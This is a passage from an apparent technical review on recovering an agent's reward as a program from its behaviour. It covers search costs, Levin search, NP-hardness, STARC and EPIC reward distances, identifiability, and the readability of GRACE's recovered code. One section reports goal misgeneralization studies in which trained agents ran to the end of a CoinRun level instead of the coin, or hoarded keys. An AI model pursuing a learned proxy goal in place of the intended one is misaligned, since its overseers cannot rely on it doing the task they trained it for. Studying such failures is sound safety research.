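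### Why removing duplicates doesn't stop the growth

Many of these formulas are the same function written differently. Of the 256 formulas with one arithmetic operator, only 186 are distinct, because $x + y$ equals $y + x$, and $x - x$ is zero whichever variable $x$ is. Duplicates are much more common among longer formulas. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated every formula in one variable with up to 10 nodes from a small library. They found 5.2 million valid expression trees but only 134,234 distinct formulas, about 39 times fewer. Of these, 119,861 contained constants that had to be fitted to data.

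Even after duplicates are removed, the number of formulas still grows exponentially with length. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used a slightly different library and counted 80,407 distinct formulas of up to 10 nodes and 1,083,803 of up to 12. Allowing two more nodes, enough for one operator and one operand, multiplied the count by about 13.

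Listing the formulas took 5 to 10 hours on one core of a desktop computer. Fitting their constants to 2,696 measurements of galaxies took about five days on 320 cores, or roughly two minutes of processor time per formula, because each fit restarted up to 340 times to avoid poor local solutions. Each fit is independent, so more computers speed up this step, but *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that removing duplicates requires comparing formulas with one another. In *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), an application to cosmology, the practical limit on formula length was only 8 or 9 nodes.

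Genetic programming avoids listing every formula, but much of its search revisits equivalent ones. Kronberger and colleagues could measure this because they had already listed them all. Only 10 to 20% of the formulas that a run visited were new once simplified. With short length limits, about half of each generation on one dataset simplified to a constant. In 50 runs per setting, genetic programming never found the best formula of up to 10 or 12 nodes. To reach the same success rate as a random search through the distinct formulas, it had to visit about ten times as many.

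That random search had an unfair advantage, since it started from a list without duplicates and ignored the computation needed for fitting. Genetic programming needed fewer evaluations of formulas on the data, because it gave each candidate only one short fit. Kronberger and colleagues also leave open whether the repeats are entirely wasted, as they may help a search continue when no small change improves the score. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) offers some evidence that a search can do without them. Its algorithm stores each formula with its equivalent forms and skips any it has already visited, which makes it more efficient without losing accuracy.

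Duplicate reward programs waste the most computation when scoring each one requires training an agent. A search that only needs the right optimal policy could also merge rewards that differ only by a positive factor or by potential-based shaping. This would remove more candidates, but adding a condition that changes the reward in some other way would still create a distinct program.

### What it costs to score one candidate

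In a small environment with a known model, value iteration can find an agent's best behaviour under a candidate reward. It repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values converge. An 8-by-8 grid with four headings, a key that may be held and a door that may be open has 1,024 states. With seven actions and 100 sweeps, value iteration takes about 717,000 updates, which run in a fraction of a second. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten more doors or boxes raise the total to about 734 million updates per candidate.

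When there are too many states to list, the alternative is to train an agent. Zhou and Li note that older IRL methods repeatedly solved the whole environment inside a loop. Eureka's search also depends on training runs. The results can justify the extra computation. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The same survey describes an option that takes less computation, in which a planner acts on each new reward directly, without training a policy.

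Computing a discriminator or ranking score takes only one pass over the stored trajectories. Evaluating a formula with $\ell$ operations on $n$ data points takes work proportional to $\ell \times n$ (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022, *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*). A formula with 20 operations therefore takes 200,000 elementary steps on 10,000 stored states, regardless of how many states the environment has.

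To see how the two factors multiply, suppose that a pass over stored data takes a millisecond, value iteration a tenth of a second and a training run 1,000 seconds. The last figure corresponds to the ten million steps of the BabyAI agents at 10,000 steps a second. Scoring every formula of a given length on one processor would then take:

| Operators | Pass over stored data | Value iteration | Training run |
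|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 26 seconds | 3 days |
| 3 | 22 minutes | 36 hours | 42 years |
| 5 | 130 days | 36 years | 357,000 years |

Scoring each program against the stored data instead of through a training run takes a million times less computation, so the same computing budget can cover programs with about three more operators. Using a thousand processors allows one or two more operators in the same amount of time.

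The low-compute score also shifts some of the burden from computation to data. Suppose that a task has several conditions and that random play meets each of them in one run out of ten, independently of the others. A program that checks two conditions and one that checks only the first disagree only about runs that meet the first and fail the second, which make up 9% of random runs. About 33 negative trajectories then give a 95% chance of including such a run. With four conditions, the share is 0.09%, and the search needs about 3,300 trajectories. Each further condition multiplies this number by ten, so exponential growth returns in the number of examples needed. Using trajectories from an agent trained on the current candidate reduces that number, since the agent already meets most of the conditions.

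Sapora and colleagues describe a failure of this kind on SortColors, the ball-swapping level. Their search sometimes returned a program that checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them. They say one relevant negative trajectory is enough to correct this. Running a program over stored data also doesn't show whether an agent can learn from it, so they still needed some training runs.

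### Levin search and the price of each extra bit

Computer scientists have a general method for finding a program when nothing is known about it except how to check its output. Leonid Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and gives a program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound

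$$\text{total time} \;\le\; 2^{\ell(p)} \times \big(\text{running time of } p + \text{time to check its output}\big),$$

where $p$ can be any program that solves the problem. If running and checking take a millisecond together, a 20-bit solution costs at most 17 minutes and a 40-bit solution at most 35 years. The bound agrees with the count of formulas, because picking one of the 1.3 million three-operator formulas takes about 20 bits.

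The share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is also the prior probability that a length prior gives to a program, so search time is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the answer. With a language model, search time depends on how likely the model is to write the program instead of on the program's length. If a model wrote a suitable reward once in 2,000 independent attempts, the search would take about as long as finding an 11-bit program, even if the code were a page long.

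Levin search needs a fast way to check each candidate program, which reward inference often lacks. Hutter notes that a modified version handles optimisation problems with a time limit, but that reinforcement learning doesn't fit the required form. Scoring programs on stored trajectories is an optimisation problem, so it fits. If scoring a program requires a trained agent, however, every check includes a reinforcement-learning problem. Random outcomes add more computation because a single run is weak evidence of how good a policy is. The version of Levin search for such tasks in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) therefore has to include repeated runs in each program's time allowance.

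Even where it applies, the method is impractical in its pure form because its running time has enormous constant factors, according to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide. The guide credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which choose the programming language carefully, train on problems of increasing difficulty and reuse subroutines from earlier solutions. GRACE similarly reuses helper functions across BabyAI levels.

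### What the proof of NP-hardness covers

An upper bound like Levin's doesn't rule out a faster method that avoids the exponential growth. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Their proof turns a known hard problem, the unbounded subset sum problem, into symbolic regression. The problem is to decide whether a target number is a sum of given weights, each used as often as needed. With weights 6, 10 and 15, the target 31 is possible ($6 + 10 + 15$) and 29 is not. The proof represents the weights and target as a single data point, here with inputs $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 10$, $x_3 = 15$ and output $y = 31$, and allows addition as the only operator. A formula with zero error, here $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, exists exactly when the sum does. A fast method for finding the best formula would therefore also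 solve subset sum quickly. A second version of the proof allows the formula to contain constants.

*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that an earlier proof of symbolic regression's NP-hardness has a notable limitation, and gives a different proof. It represents the space of all formulas as a graph and shows that finding the best formula corresponds to solving a hard problem about trees in that graph.

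NP-hardness has limited bearing on reward inference because it concerns the worst case. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, and a standard table-filling method solves it quickly for small whole numbers. The proof gives no reason to think that the rewards people care about resemble the hard cases. The proof also assumes known output values, so it applies directly to fitting a formula to a neural reward but not to inferring a reward from demonstrations. NP-hardness alone also doesn't establish that the time must grow exponentially.

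### How often searches recover the right formula

*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) tested two programs on 117 known formulas, with five attempts of up to 30 minutes at each. TiSR rediscovered 69.4% of them. SymbolicRegression.jl rediscovered 44.7%, up from 26.7% in an earlier test. The new test limited the search to formulas at most 50% longer than the true one, while the earlier test used the same limit for all problems. The tests also differed in other ways, but part of the gain may come from telling the program roughly how long the answer is, which nobody could do for an unknown reward.

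In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for symbolic regression and compared it with PySR, the genetic-programming system described earlier. They counted an answer as accurate if its largest relative error on test points was within a tolerance.

| Benchmark | PySR | SymbolicLM |
|---|---|---|
| 119 physics formulas (Feynman) | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| PhysSymbArena, built by the same team | 50.6% | 55.1% |
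| Physics formulas in transformed notation | 34.2% | 41.4% |

Without a search, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 33.6% on PhysSymbArena. Yao and colleagues say that existing searches built around a language model can take hours per equation, partly because a single error figure doesn't show whether the equation's structure or its constants are wrong.

Yao and colleagues report these only as averages over formulas of many lengths. Kronberger and colleagues' experiments are more informative about length. When they raised the limit from 12 nodes to 20, genetic programming found a better fit to one dataset than any 12-node formula could give. A larger space contains more good fits, so a search for an accurate formula may get easier as the limit rises. But IRL needs the particular formula that the agent is pursuing, and extra good fits make that formula harder to identify.

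The number of variables seems to be the more tractable problem. *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (2025) reduced the number of inputs before the search and found that every method it tested then recovered significantly more formulas. In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on logs of people practising mental skills and used it to pick out the important features before searching for formulas. On simulated learners with known laws, this method recovered the laws as long as the noise was low.

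*MorphingNet* (2026) fits a network that is itself a large formula to the data and then reduces it, instead of searching through formulas one at a time. On synthetic data with 5 to 50 inputs, it recovered the exact formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its library contained the necessary functions. Every recovered formula excluded the irrelevant inputs, and one fitted formula shrank from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants. The number of possible formulas therefore does not set a minimum on the computation needed when the data contain exact target values, but inference from demonstrations has no such values.

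### How methods keep the search affordable

Zhou and Li fix the program's structure because they think a direct search over programs easily becomes intractable. This leaves only the holes to search, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. With ten values per hole, 5 holes have 100,000 combinations and 12 have a trillion. Their sampler avoids trying them all, and because the sampled programs share one agent's trajectories, an extra candidate requires no extra training.

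A limit on length or depth doesn't fix an expression's structure in advance, but it excludes every expression beyond the limit. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) contrasts searching all of a restricted space with genetic programming, which searches only part of an almost complete space. When inferring a reward, a limit is safe only if there is reason to believe that the agent's goal is short in the chosen notation.

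Sapora and colleagues do not fix the program length and rely on the language model to propose good candidates. With a population of 20 and 100 generations, GRACE makes 2,000 rewrites, which matches its average of 2,000 model calls per MuJoCo task. An exhaustive search limited to 2,000 candidates could not cover the 16,384 two-operator formulas in the table above, and there are about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ formulas with ten operators.

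They also limit training. The ten training phases in the MuJoCo experiments share one fixed budget of environment steps. Giving each of the 2,000 programs that full budget would have taken 2,000 times as many steps.

| Approach | Candidates scored | Cost of one score | What the search cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch (Zhou and Li) | 16 per round | Pass over a shared agent's trajectories | Any other structure |
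| Lattice (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues) | 172 of 930 | 0.4 seconds, given a model of the environment | Formulas outside the grammar |
| Every short formula (Bartlett and colleagues) | 119,861 | Repeated fits to known values | Formulas of more than 10 nodes |
| Evolved trees (Sheikh and colleagues) | Up to 50 per generation | Training a policy | Trees of more than three layers |
| Language model (Sapora and colleagues) | About 2,000 per MuJoCo task | Pass over stored states, plus the model call that wrote the program | Programs the model never writes |

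Scoring candidate programs can take a lot of compute even when the proposals are good. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses traces from an expert to build programs that guide a smaller language model. It doesn't infer a reward, but it reports the compute used for proposing and scoring separately. For one group of tasks, extracting candidate rules from the traces took 6 model calls and about 65,000 tokens, while scoring just nine programs took 29,412 calls and 104 million tokens. A reward search that judged each candidate by running a large model as the agent would probably also use far more compute for scoring than for proposing.

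### Why states with many numbers are difficult for GRACE

Sapora and colleagues attribute GRACE's weak result on Humanoid to the language model's trouble with long lists of numbers. They see this as part of a key limitation, which is that GRACE scales poorly to high-dimensional states, where extracting features manually in code is often brittle or infeasible.

The statistics that GRACE puts in the prompt may add to the problem, because means, percentiles and differences between groups describe one number at a time and can miss a relation between two, such as a torso staying above a foot. The number of pairs grows from 45 for a state of 10 numbers to 19,900 for a state of 200, which is far too many to print in a prompt. Genetic programming has a similar difficulty, and Makke and Chawla report that it does not scale to data with many dimensions.

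Sapora and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Humanoid differs from Hopper in its movements and in how hard it is to learn to balance, as well as in the length of its state. They also report only the average number of model calls, so it is unclear whether Humanoid needed more. As a remedy, they propose letting the reward code call trained image recognisers, or leaving one hard component of the program to a small neural network. Both would give the search a few meaningful quantities instead of many raw ones.

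### An experiment that would separate the two causes

No published study appears to vary the length of the reward program and the size of the environment separately. Zhou and Li tested finished programs in larger mazes, which evaluates the programs rather than the search for them. Sapora and colleagues' tasks differ in length, objects and type of state all at once.

*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), a study of ordinary symbolic regression, provides part of an experimental design. It ranks its target formulas by length, and one experiment uses eight targets of similar length but different structure, so the size of the search space cannot explain a failure there. An IRL version could use ground-truth rewards with one, two, four and eight conditions, with ten rewards for each number of conditions, and train a demonstrator on each reward in the same family of grids.

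The grids would have to vary in room size and in the number of irrelevant objects. Enlarging the rooms adds states but no new quantities for a program to refer to, so it should mainly increase the computation needed for value iteration or training. Adding irrelevant objects gives programs more to refer to, so it should increase the number of candidates as well. The researchers would record how many candidates each search scored, how much computation and simulation it used, and whether the reward it found matched the ground-truth reward on every possible trajectory in a small test grid.

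With four lengths, four room sizes and ten rewards of each length, this comes to 160 searches, or 320,000 model calls at GRACE's rate. Varying the irrelevant objects would multiply that number. An exhaustive search should slow down by a roughly constant factor for each added condition, whatever the room size. We can't make the same prediction for a language model, because the number of calls it needs depends on how familiar the goal is. A long but conventional goal might take fewer calls than a short, strange one.

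## Whether the recovered program is the agent's reward

A search that stays within its budget returns a program. Researchers use three different standards to judge whether such a program is correct:

1. The program separates demonstrations from other trajectories.
2. An agent trained on the program performs well under the ground-truth reward.
3. The program agrees with the ground-truth reward up to changes that never alter behaviour.

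### A case where the standards come apart

Suppose an agent chooses once among four rooms and the run then ends. In every demonstration the agent goes to room A, and the negative trajectories happen to include only rooms C and D. The table shows the reward that the ground-truth function and three candidate programs assign to each room.

| | Ground truth | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
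| Room A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Room B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Room C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Room D | 0 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| Separates the trajectories | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trains the best policy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agrees with the ground truth | yes | no | no | yes |

X ranks every demonstration above every negative, but an agent trained on it goes to room B, which no recorded trajectory visited. Training on Y produces the right behaviour until someone closes room A. The agent then goes to D, which is worth nothing, instead of B. The locked-door programs likewise produce identical behaviour until someone unlocks the door. Z is ten times the ground truth minus 5. Every run loses the same 5 points, so Z ranks all policies correctly.

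A program can also meet the third standard but fail the first if the score compares single steps, because shaping can give a step away from the goal a higher reward than a step towards it. This happens in the formula distilled from a neural reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Three kinds of change to a reward preserve its ranking of all policies: multiplying it by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a box contains a coin half the time, a reward of 1 for opening it gives the same expected return as a reward of 2 for finding a coin and 0 for finding the box empty. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

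Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built a family of distances on this result. A STARC distance takes three steps to compute. The first replaces each reward by a standard version without shaping or redistribution. One way to do this uses the value $V$ that some fixed policy, such as random choice, would earn from each state:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

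The second step divides the result by its size, which removes the scale. The third measures how far apart the two results are.

In the example, random choice earns 1.5 on average under the ground truth, so the first step turns 3, 2, 1, 0 into 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5. The second step divides these by 2.24, the square root of the sum of their squares. Z yields the same four numbers, so its distance from the ground truth is 0. X's distance is 0.81 and Y's is 1.26, while the exact opposite of the ground truth would have a distance of 2.

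Y is further from the true reward than X, even though it trains the better policy. The distance takes every policy into account, and Y puts three of the six pairs of rooms in the wrong order, while X gets one pair wrong and ties another. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. The loss is the true return given up by switching to a policy that the candidate reward rates at least as highly. Someone who only needs the best policy in one fixed environment can still accept Y.

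The older EPIC distance doesn't remove redistribution of reward between outcomes. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues found a correlation with the actual loss of 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance with the same settings. Distances are harder to estimate when states are continuous. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the four test rewards in the expected order of distance from the ground truth, so they can rank candidates, but their absolute values are unreliable.

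No paper that infers reward programs from demonstrations appears to report either distance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports EPIC, but for programs written from task descriptions. Sapora and colleagues report ranking accuracy and the performance of trained agents, which are the first two standards. Shehab and colleagues use an exact criterion, counting two reward machines as equivalent if their optimal agents choose every action with the same probability after every history. This is stricter than requiring a good trained policy, but it applies only to the environment where they test it.

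The EPIC and STARC distances could be computed for small grid worlds, where the true reward is public. A program that remembers earlier events would first need its memory added to the state, because both distances compare rewards for single transitions.

### Two goals that GRACE misread

GRACE's mistakes on OpenTwoDoors and SortColors show how a wrong program can fit the data. Its programs often ignored the order of the two doors and sometimes ignored where the agent dropped the two balls.

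In the door task, the positive examples were part of the problem, because both doors are open in the last state of a demonstration, whichever was opened first. The untrained agent that supplied the negative examples would seldom open both doors. A program that checks for two open doors therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

Suppose there are eight demonstrations and eight negatives, and each run counts as one item. The program that ignores order gets all 64 pairs of a demonstration and a negative right. In a ninth negative, the agent opens both doors in the wrong order. The program gives this run the same reward as the demonstrations, so the eight new pairs are tied and the accuracy falls to 64/72, or 0.89. GRACE can then give the language model this run to correct the program.

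The correction may still be wrong. A successful run ends as the agent opens the second door, so the agent faces that door in the last state. A program could check which door the agent faces at the end instead of tracking the order in which it opened them. Ruling out this shortcut would require another negative example, in which the agent opens the doors in the wrong order and then walks back to face the door that should have come second.

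The gap in the SortColors data was in the negative examples. The last state shows which room each ball is in, so the positive examples contain the missing condition. But an untrained agent would rarely pick up and drop both balls, and without such a run, a program that leaves out the location isn't penalised. A useful negative example would be a run in which the agent picks up each ball and puts it back in its original room.

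Both repairs require someone to know which run is relevant, and a person who can supply the wrong-order run already knows that order matters. Sapora and colleagues also suggest treating all of a learner's runs as negatives. An agent trained on the program that ignores order would probably produce wrong-order runs by itself. But if the expert didn't care about order and went to the nearer door first, labelling those runs as failures would add a condition that was not part of the goal. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE can infer the wrong intent from demonstrations alone.

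### Is the shortest fitting program the true one?

If several programs fit the agent's trajectories, concluding that the shortest is probably its reward assumes that the true goal is short, that the hypothesis language is not biased against it, and that the method models the agent's errors correctly.

The first premise holds for most benchmarks because people wrote their goals to be short, so success on them is weak evidence about agents whose goals nobody wrote down. Even where the true goal is short, the shortest program that fits the data may be shorter. It cannot be longer if the true program belongs to the language and fits the data, so choosing by length tends to drop conditions that the data never tested. GRACE has no explicit penalty on length, but both of the incorrect goals it recovered also omit untested conditions.

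The second premise affects how much data the search needs. Suppose an agent that ignores order would open the two doors in either order equally often. Each demonstration in the required order doubles the odds in favour of the program with the order condition, which offsets one bit of extra length. In a language with an "and then" operator, the condition might take 3 bits, and four demonstrations would outweigh it. In a language where the program has to store a flag and test it later, the condition might take 20 bits, and the search would need 21 demonstrations.

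There is no agreed way to choose a neutral language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favoured answer is a single symbol. When a language model proposes the programs, it is biased towards goals that people often write about, which helps with ordinary tasks but hurts when the agent has an unusual goal.

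### Goals and flawed planning

The third premise is the subject of Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour. If an agent always fetches a key and opens a door, all of these pairs explain it perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| chooses the best plan | 1 for opening the door |
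| chooses the worst plan | −1 for opening the door |
| fetches the key and opens the door, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that the agent in fact takes |

The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so preferring short programs barely helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite. The last two pairs need a description of the agent's behaviour, but any pair that explains the behaviour already provides one, because running its planner on its reward generates the policy. So in any reasonable language, the last two pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

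More demonstrations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Every reward is consistent with that policy under some planner, so a helper who knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out a serious mistake. Whatever policy the helper follows, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. For a human, it would have to describe every bias in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and between people, so a reasonable pair would contain choices that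 the behaviour doesn't determine. They conclude that inference needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply.

Critics of the conjecture object that the arguments for it show that a realistic pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour. If people act by planning towards goals, the planner and the goals may be that shortest description, and the degenerate pairs built from them would be slightly longer. One point in the conjecture's favour is that a realistic pair also determines how biased each decision is, and nobody knows a simple way to calculate this from behaviour alone.

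Another objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. A physicist could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws. The cases differ, however, because someone who could predict a person's every action would still have to choose which parts of the behaviour to treat as goals and which as mistakes. Neither objection does much to rule out the reversed pair, because if each of its two minus signs adds one bit, simplicity favours the goal over its opposite by only 4 to 1.

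Program searches avoid most of this by fixing the planner in advance, usually as optimal or maximum-entropy. With a maximum-entropy planner, neither the reversed reward nor the zero reward explains the behaviour. A reward for copying the agent's actions still does, but its program now has to contain either the whole policy or a planner of its own. It is therefore usually longer than a program for the actual goal, so preferring shorter programs again helps to rule it out. However, the demonstrations cannot confirm that the assumed planner is right. If it is wrong, the agent's errors and habits become part of the reward program, like the inferred rule that the fork goes on the table before the spoon.

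### What more data and other environments can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives what an unlimited number of demonstrations in one environment would determine about the reward if the assumption about the planner is correct.

An optimal agent's trajectories show only which actions are best in the states it visits. In other states, the reward could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the usual path worthwhile. In the four-room example, the agent always goes to A, which fits program Y as well as it fits the ground truth.

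An agent that makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about its reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent pursuing the ground-truth reward would choose the four rooms 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. Apart from rounding, the natural logarithm of the ratio between neighbouring percentages is 1, which is the difference between those rooms' rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that unlimited trajectories from such an agent determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution between outcomes, and the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach. They caution that real data are limited and that people rarely follow the assumed model exactly.

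Data from other environments can distinguish between rewards that more data from the same environment cannot. If someone closes room A, an optimal agent goes to B under the ground truth and to D under Y. Closing B as well reveals the rest of the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data always narrows the possible rewards if each source rules out a reward that the other allows. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed one. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that enough environments can remove this ambiguity for an optimal agent, but this doesn't solve the problem they raise, because an unknown planner can explain any behaviour in any environment.

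A reward recovered in one environment may also be wrong in another. Suppose pushing a door always opens it in the building where the demonstrations took place, but sometimes fails in a new building. No demonstration contains a failed push, so a reward that gives a million points for one fits the data perfectly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever an action's effects change, rewards that fit the old data equally well can assign that action any average value. A short program is unlikely to contain a bonus for stuck doors, but that protection comes from the prior, not the demonstrations. Zhou and Li's programs kept working in larger mazes partly because they referred to events that kept the same meaning there.

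### The agent that ran past the coin

The ground-truth reward, which has so far served as the right answer, is not the right answer for an agent trained in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

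Nobody appears to have run a program search on this agent, but at least three short programs would fit its trajectories from the training levels: one that rewards touching the coin, one that rewards touching the end wall, and one that rewards moving right. Random play seldom reaches the end of a level, so all three would separate the demonstrations from negative examples generated by random play.

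The prior would then determine which program is returned. A search biased toward short programs would probably return the reward for moving right, because it needs only the agent's position. A language model would probably return the reward for the coin, because such games normally reward collecting it. The coin program would be at distance zero from the ground truth but would still predict the agent's behaviour wrongly. Agreement with the training reward is therefore the wrong standard for judging whether a program describes what an agent has learned to pursue.

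New levels separate the candidates:

| Level | Coin program predicts | Wall program predicts | Rightward program predicts | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end | went to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | goes to the coin | goes to the end | goes to the end | usually went to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | goes to the coin | stays at the wall | passes through | passed through all 114 times it got there |

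The agent's network includes a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were highest next to the wall and that the coin made no clear difference to them. A formula fitted to the critic would therefore point to the wall program, even though the third level rules out that program as a description of what the agent does.

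Moving the coin is a limited test, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. If an agent pursuing the coin gets it in 95% of levels and one that ignores it gets it in 55%, each coin collected multiplies the odds in favour of the coin program by only 1.7, while each coin missed divides them by 9. Putting the coin on a ledge away from the direct route would make the test more informative.

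Varying the training levels can also change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. Retraining produces a different agent, however, so to find out what an existing agent pursues, researchers have to watch that same agent in new levels.

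The competing goals don't have to match perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up one key and earned the agent a reward. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A search on the training mazes could easily return a reward for keys, which would predict this agent's behaviour better than the reward it was trained on.

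A search will also return a reward program for an agent that isn't pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents in a small gridworld were goal-directed by comparing how well goal-directed and undirected policies explained a trajectory. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it needs a prior over possible goals, which could be based on program length.

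Reporting only the best program hides most of this uncertainty. GRACE keeps 20 programs and returns the one with the highest fitness, even though several may fit the data perfectly. Researchers could instead keep every program that ties, predict what an agent pursuing each one would do, and look for an environment where the predictions differ. Roy and Huang's distinguishing queries already do this for temporal formulas. One level would be enough to distinguish the three CoinRun programs if it had the coin on a ledge off the direct route and an end wall that the agent could walk through.

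## Whether reward code is readable and checkable

A program that matches the agent's reward still explains little if nobody can follow it. Sapora and colleagues call rewards written as Python code "inherently interpretable and verifiable", and Sheikh and colleagues argue that symbolic rewards suit formal verification better than neural ones. Descriptions like these combine four claims:

- a person can read the program and tell what it rewards
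- a person can predict how an agent trained on it will behave
- a person can find a mistake in it and correct it
- someone can prove that it has a certain property in every possible run.

Three recovered rewards, all with published code, differ a great deal on these points.

### A timer, a hopping robot and a helicopter

GRACE's reward for setting a timer on an Android phone takes up about 220 lines of Python, most of them helper functions with descriptive names. Its core, in simplified form, is:

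```python
def reward(screen, instruction):
    goal = digits(parse_requested_time(instruction))  # "5 minutes" -> "500"
    score = 0.2 if timer_tab_selected(screen) else 0.0
    shown = timer_digits(screen)
    if shown is None:
        return score
    if shown == goal:
        return 100.0
    return min(score + 0.7 * matching_start(shown, goal) / len(goal), 0.99)
```

Someone who has never seen the program can work out the reward at each step. For a five-minute timer, an agent on the Timer tab receives 0.2 with an empty keypad, 0.43 after typing 5, 0.67 after typing 50 and 100 after typing 500. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even if the timer has not started. A user who also wants the timer to start would notice immediately that the code does not require it.

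GRACE's reward for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, is only 36 lines long but harder to understand. The program refers to the numbers in the robot's state only by their position in a list. Writing $s^+$ for $\max(0, s)$ and $s^-$ for $\max(0, -s)$, the whole program comes to

$$r = 3s_5^+ - s_5^- - \sum_{i=0,1}\left(2s_i^+ + 2.5s_i^-\right) - \sum_{i=2,3,4,6,7,10} s_i^+.$$

The comments justify the terms by comparing two groups of states. For example, feature 5 earns a bonus when it is positive because "expert states are typically positive". In the usual numbering of Hopper's observations, feature 5 is the robot's forward speed, which would explain the bonus, but the word "speed" does not appear in the program.

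Some of the comments are also wrong. One describes a strong bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1, which are typically negative in expert states. But the code below it adds $2\min(0, s)$, which is negative when $s$ is negative, so it lowers the reward. A later line subtracts another 0.5 per unit.

| Value of feature 0 | Reward according to the comments | Reward from the code |
|---|---|---|
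| −1 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| +1 | −2 | −2 |

The program therefore gives +1 a higher reward than −1, although the expert is on the negative side according to the comments. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the ground-truth reward, so the error was not visible in their scores.

The formula Sheikh and colleagues give for PixelCopter, a helicopter game, has 22 operations, while the neural reward they compare it with has 5,634 parameters. They name the formula's eight inputs, which include the helicopter's position, its distance to the ceiling and the agent's last action. They decline to call the formula interpretable and claim only that it is easier to parse. They add that it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables.

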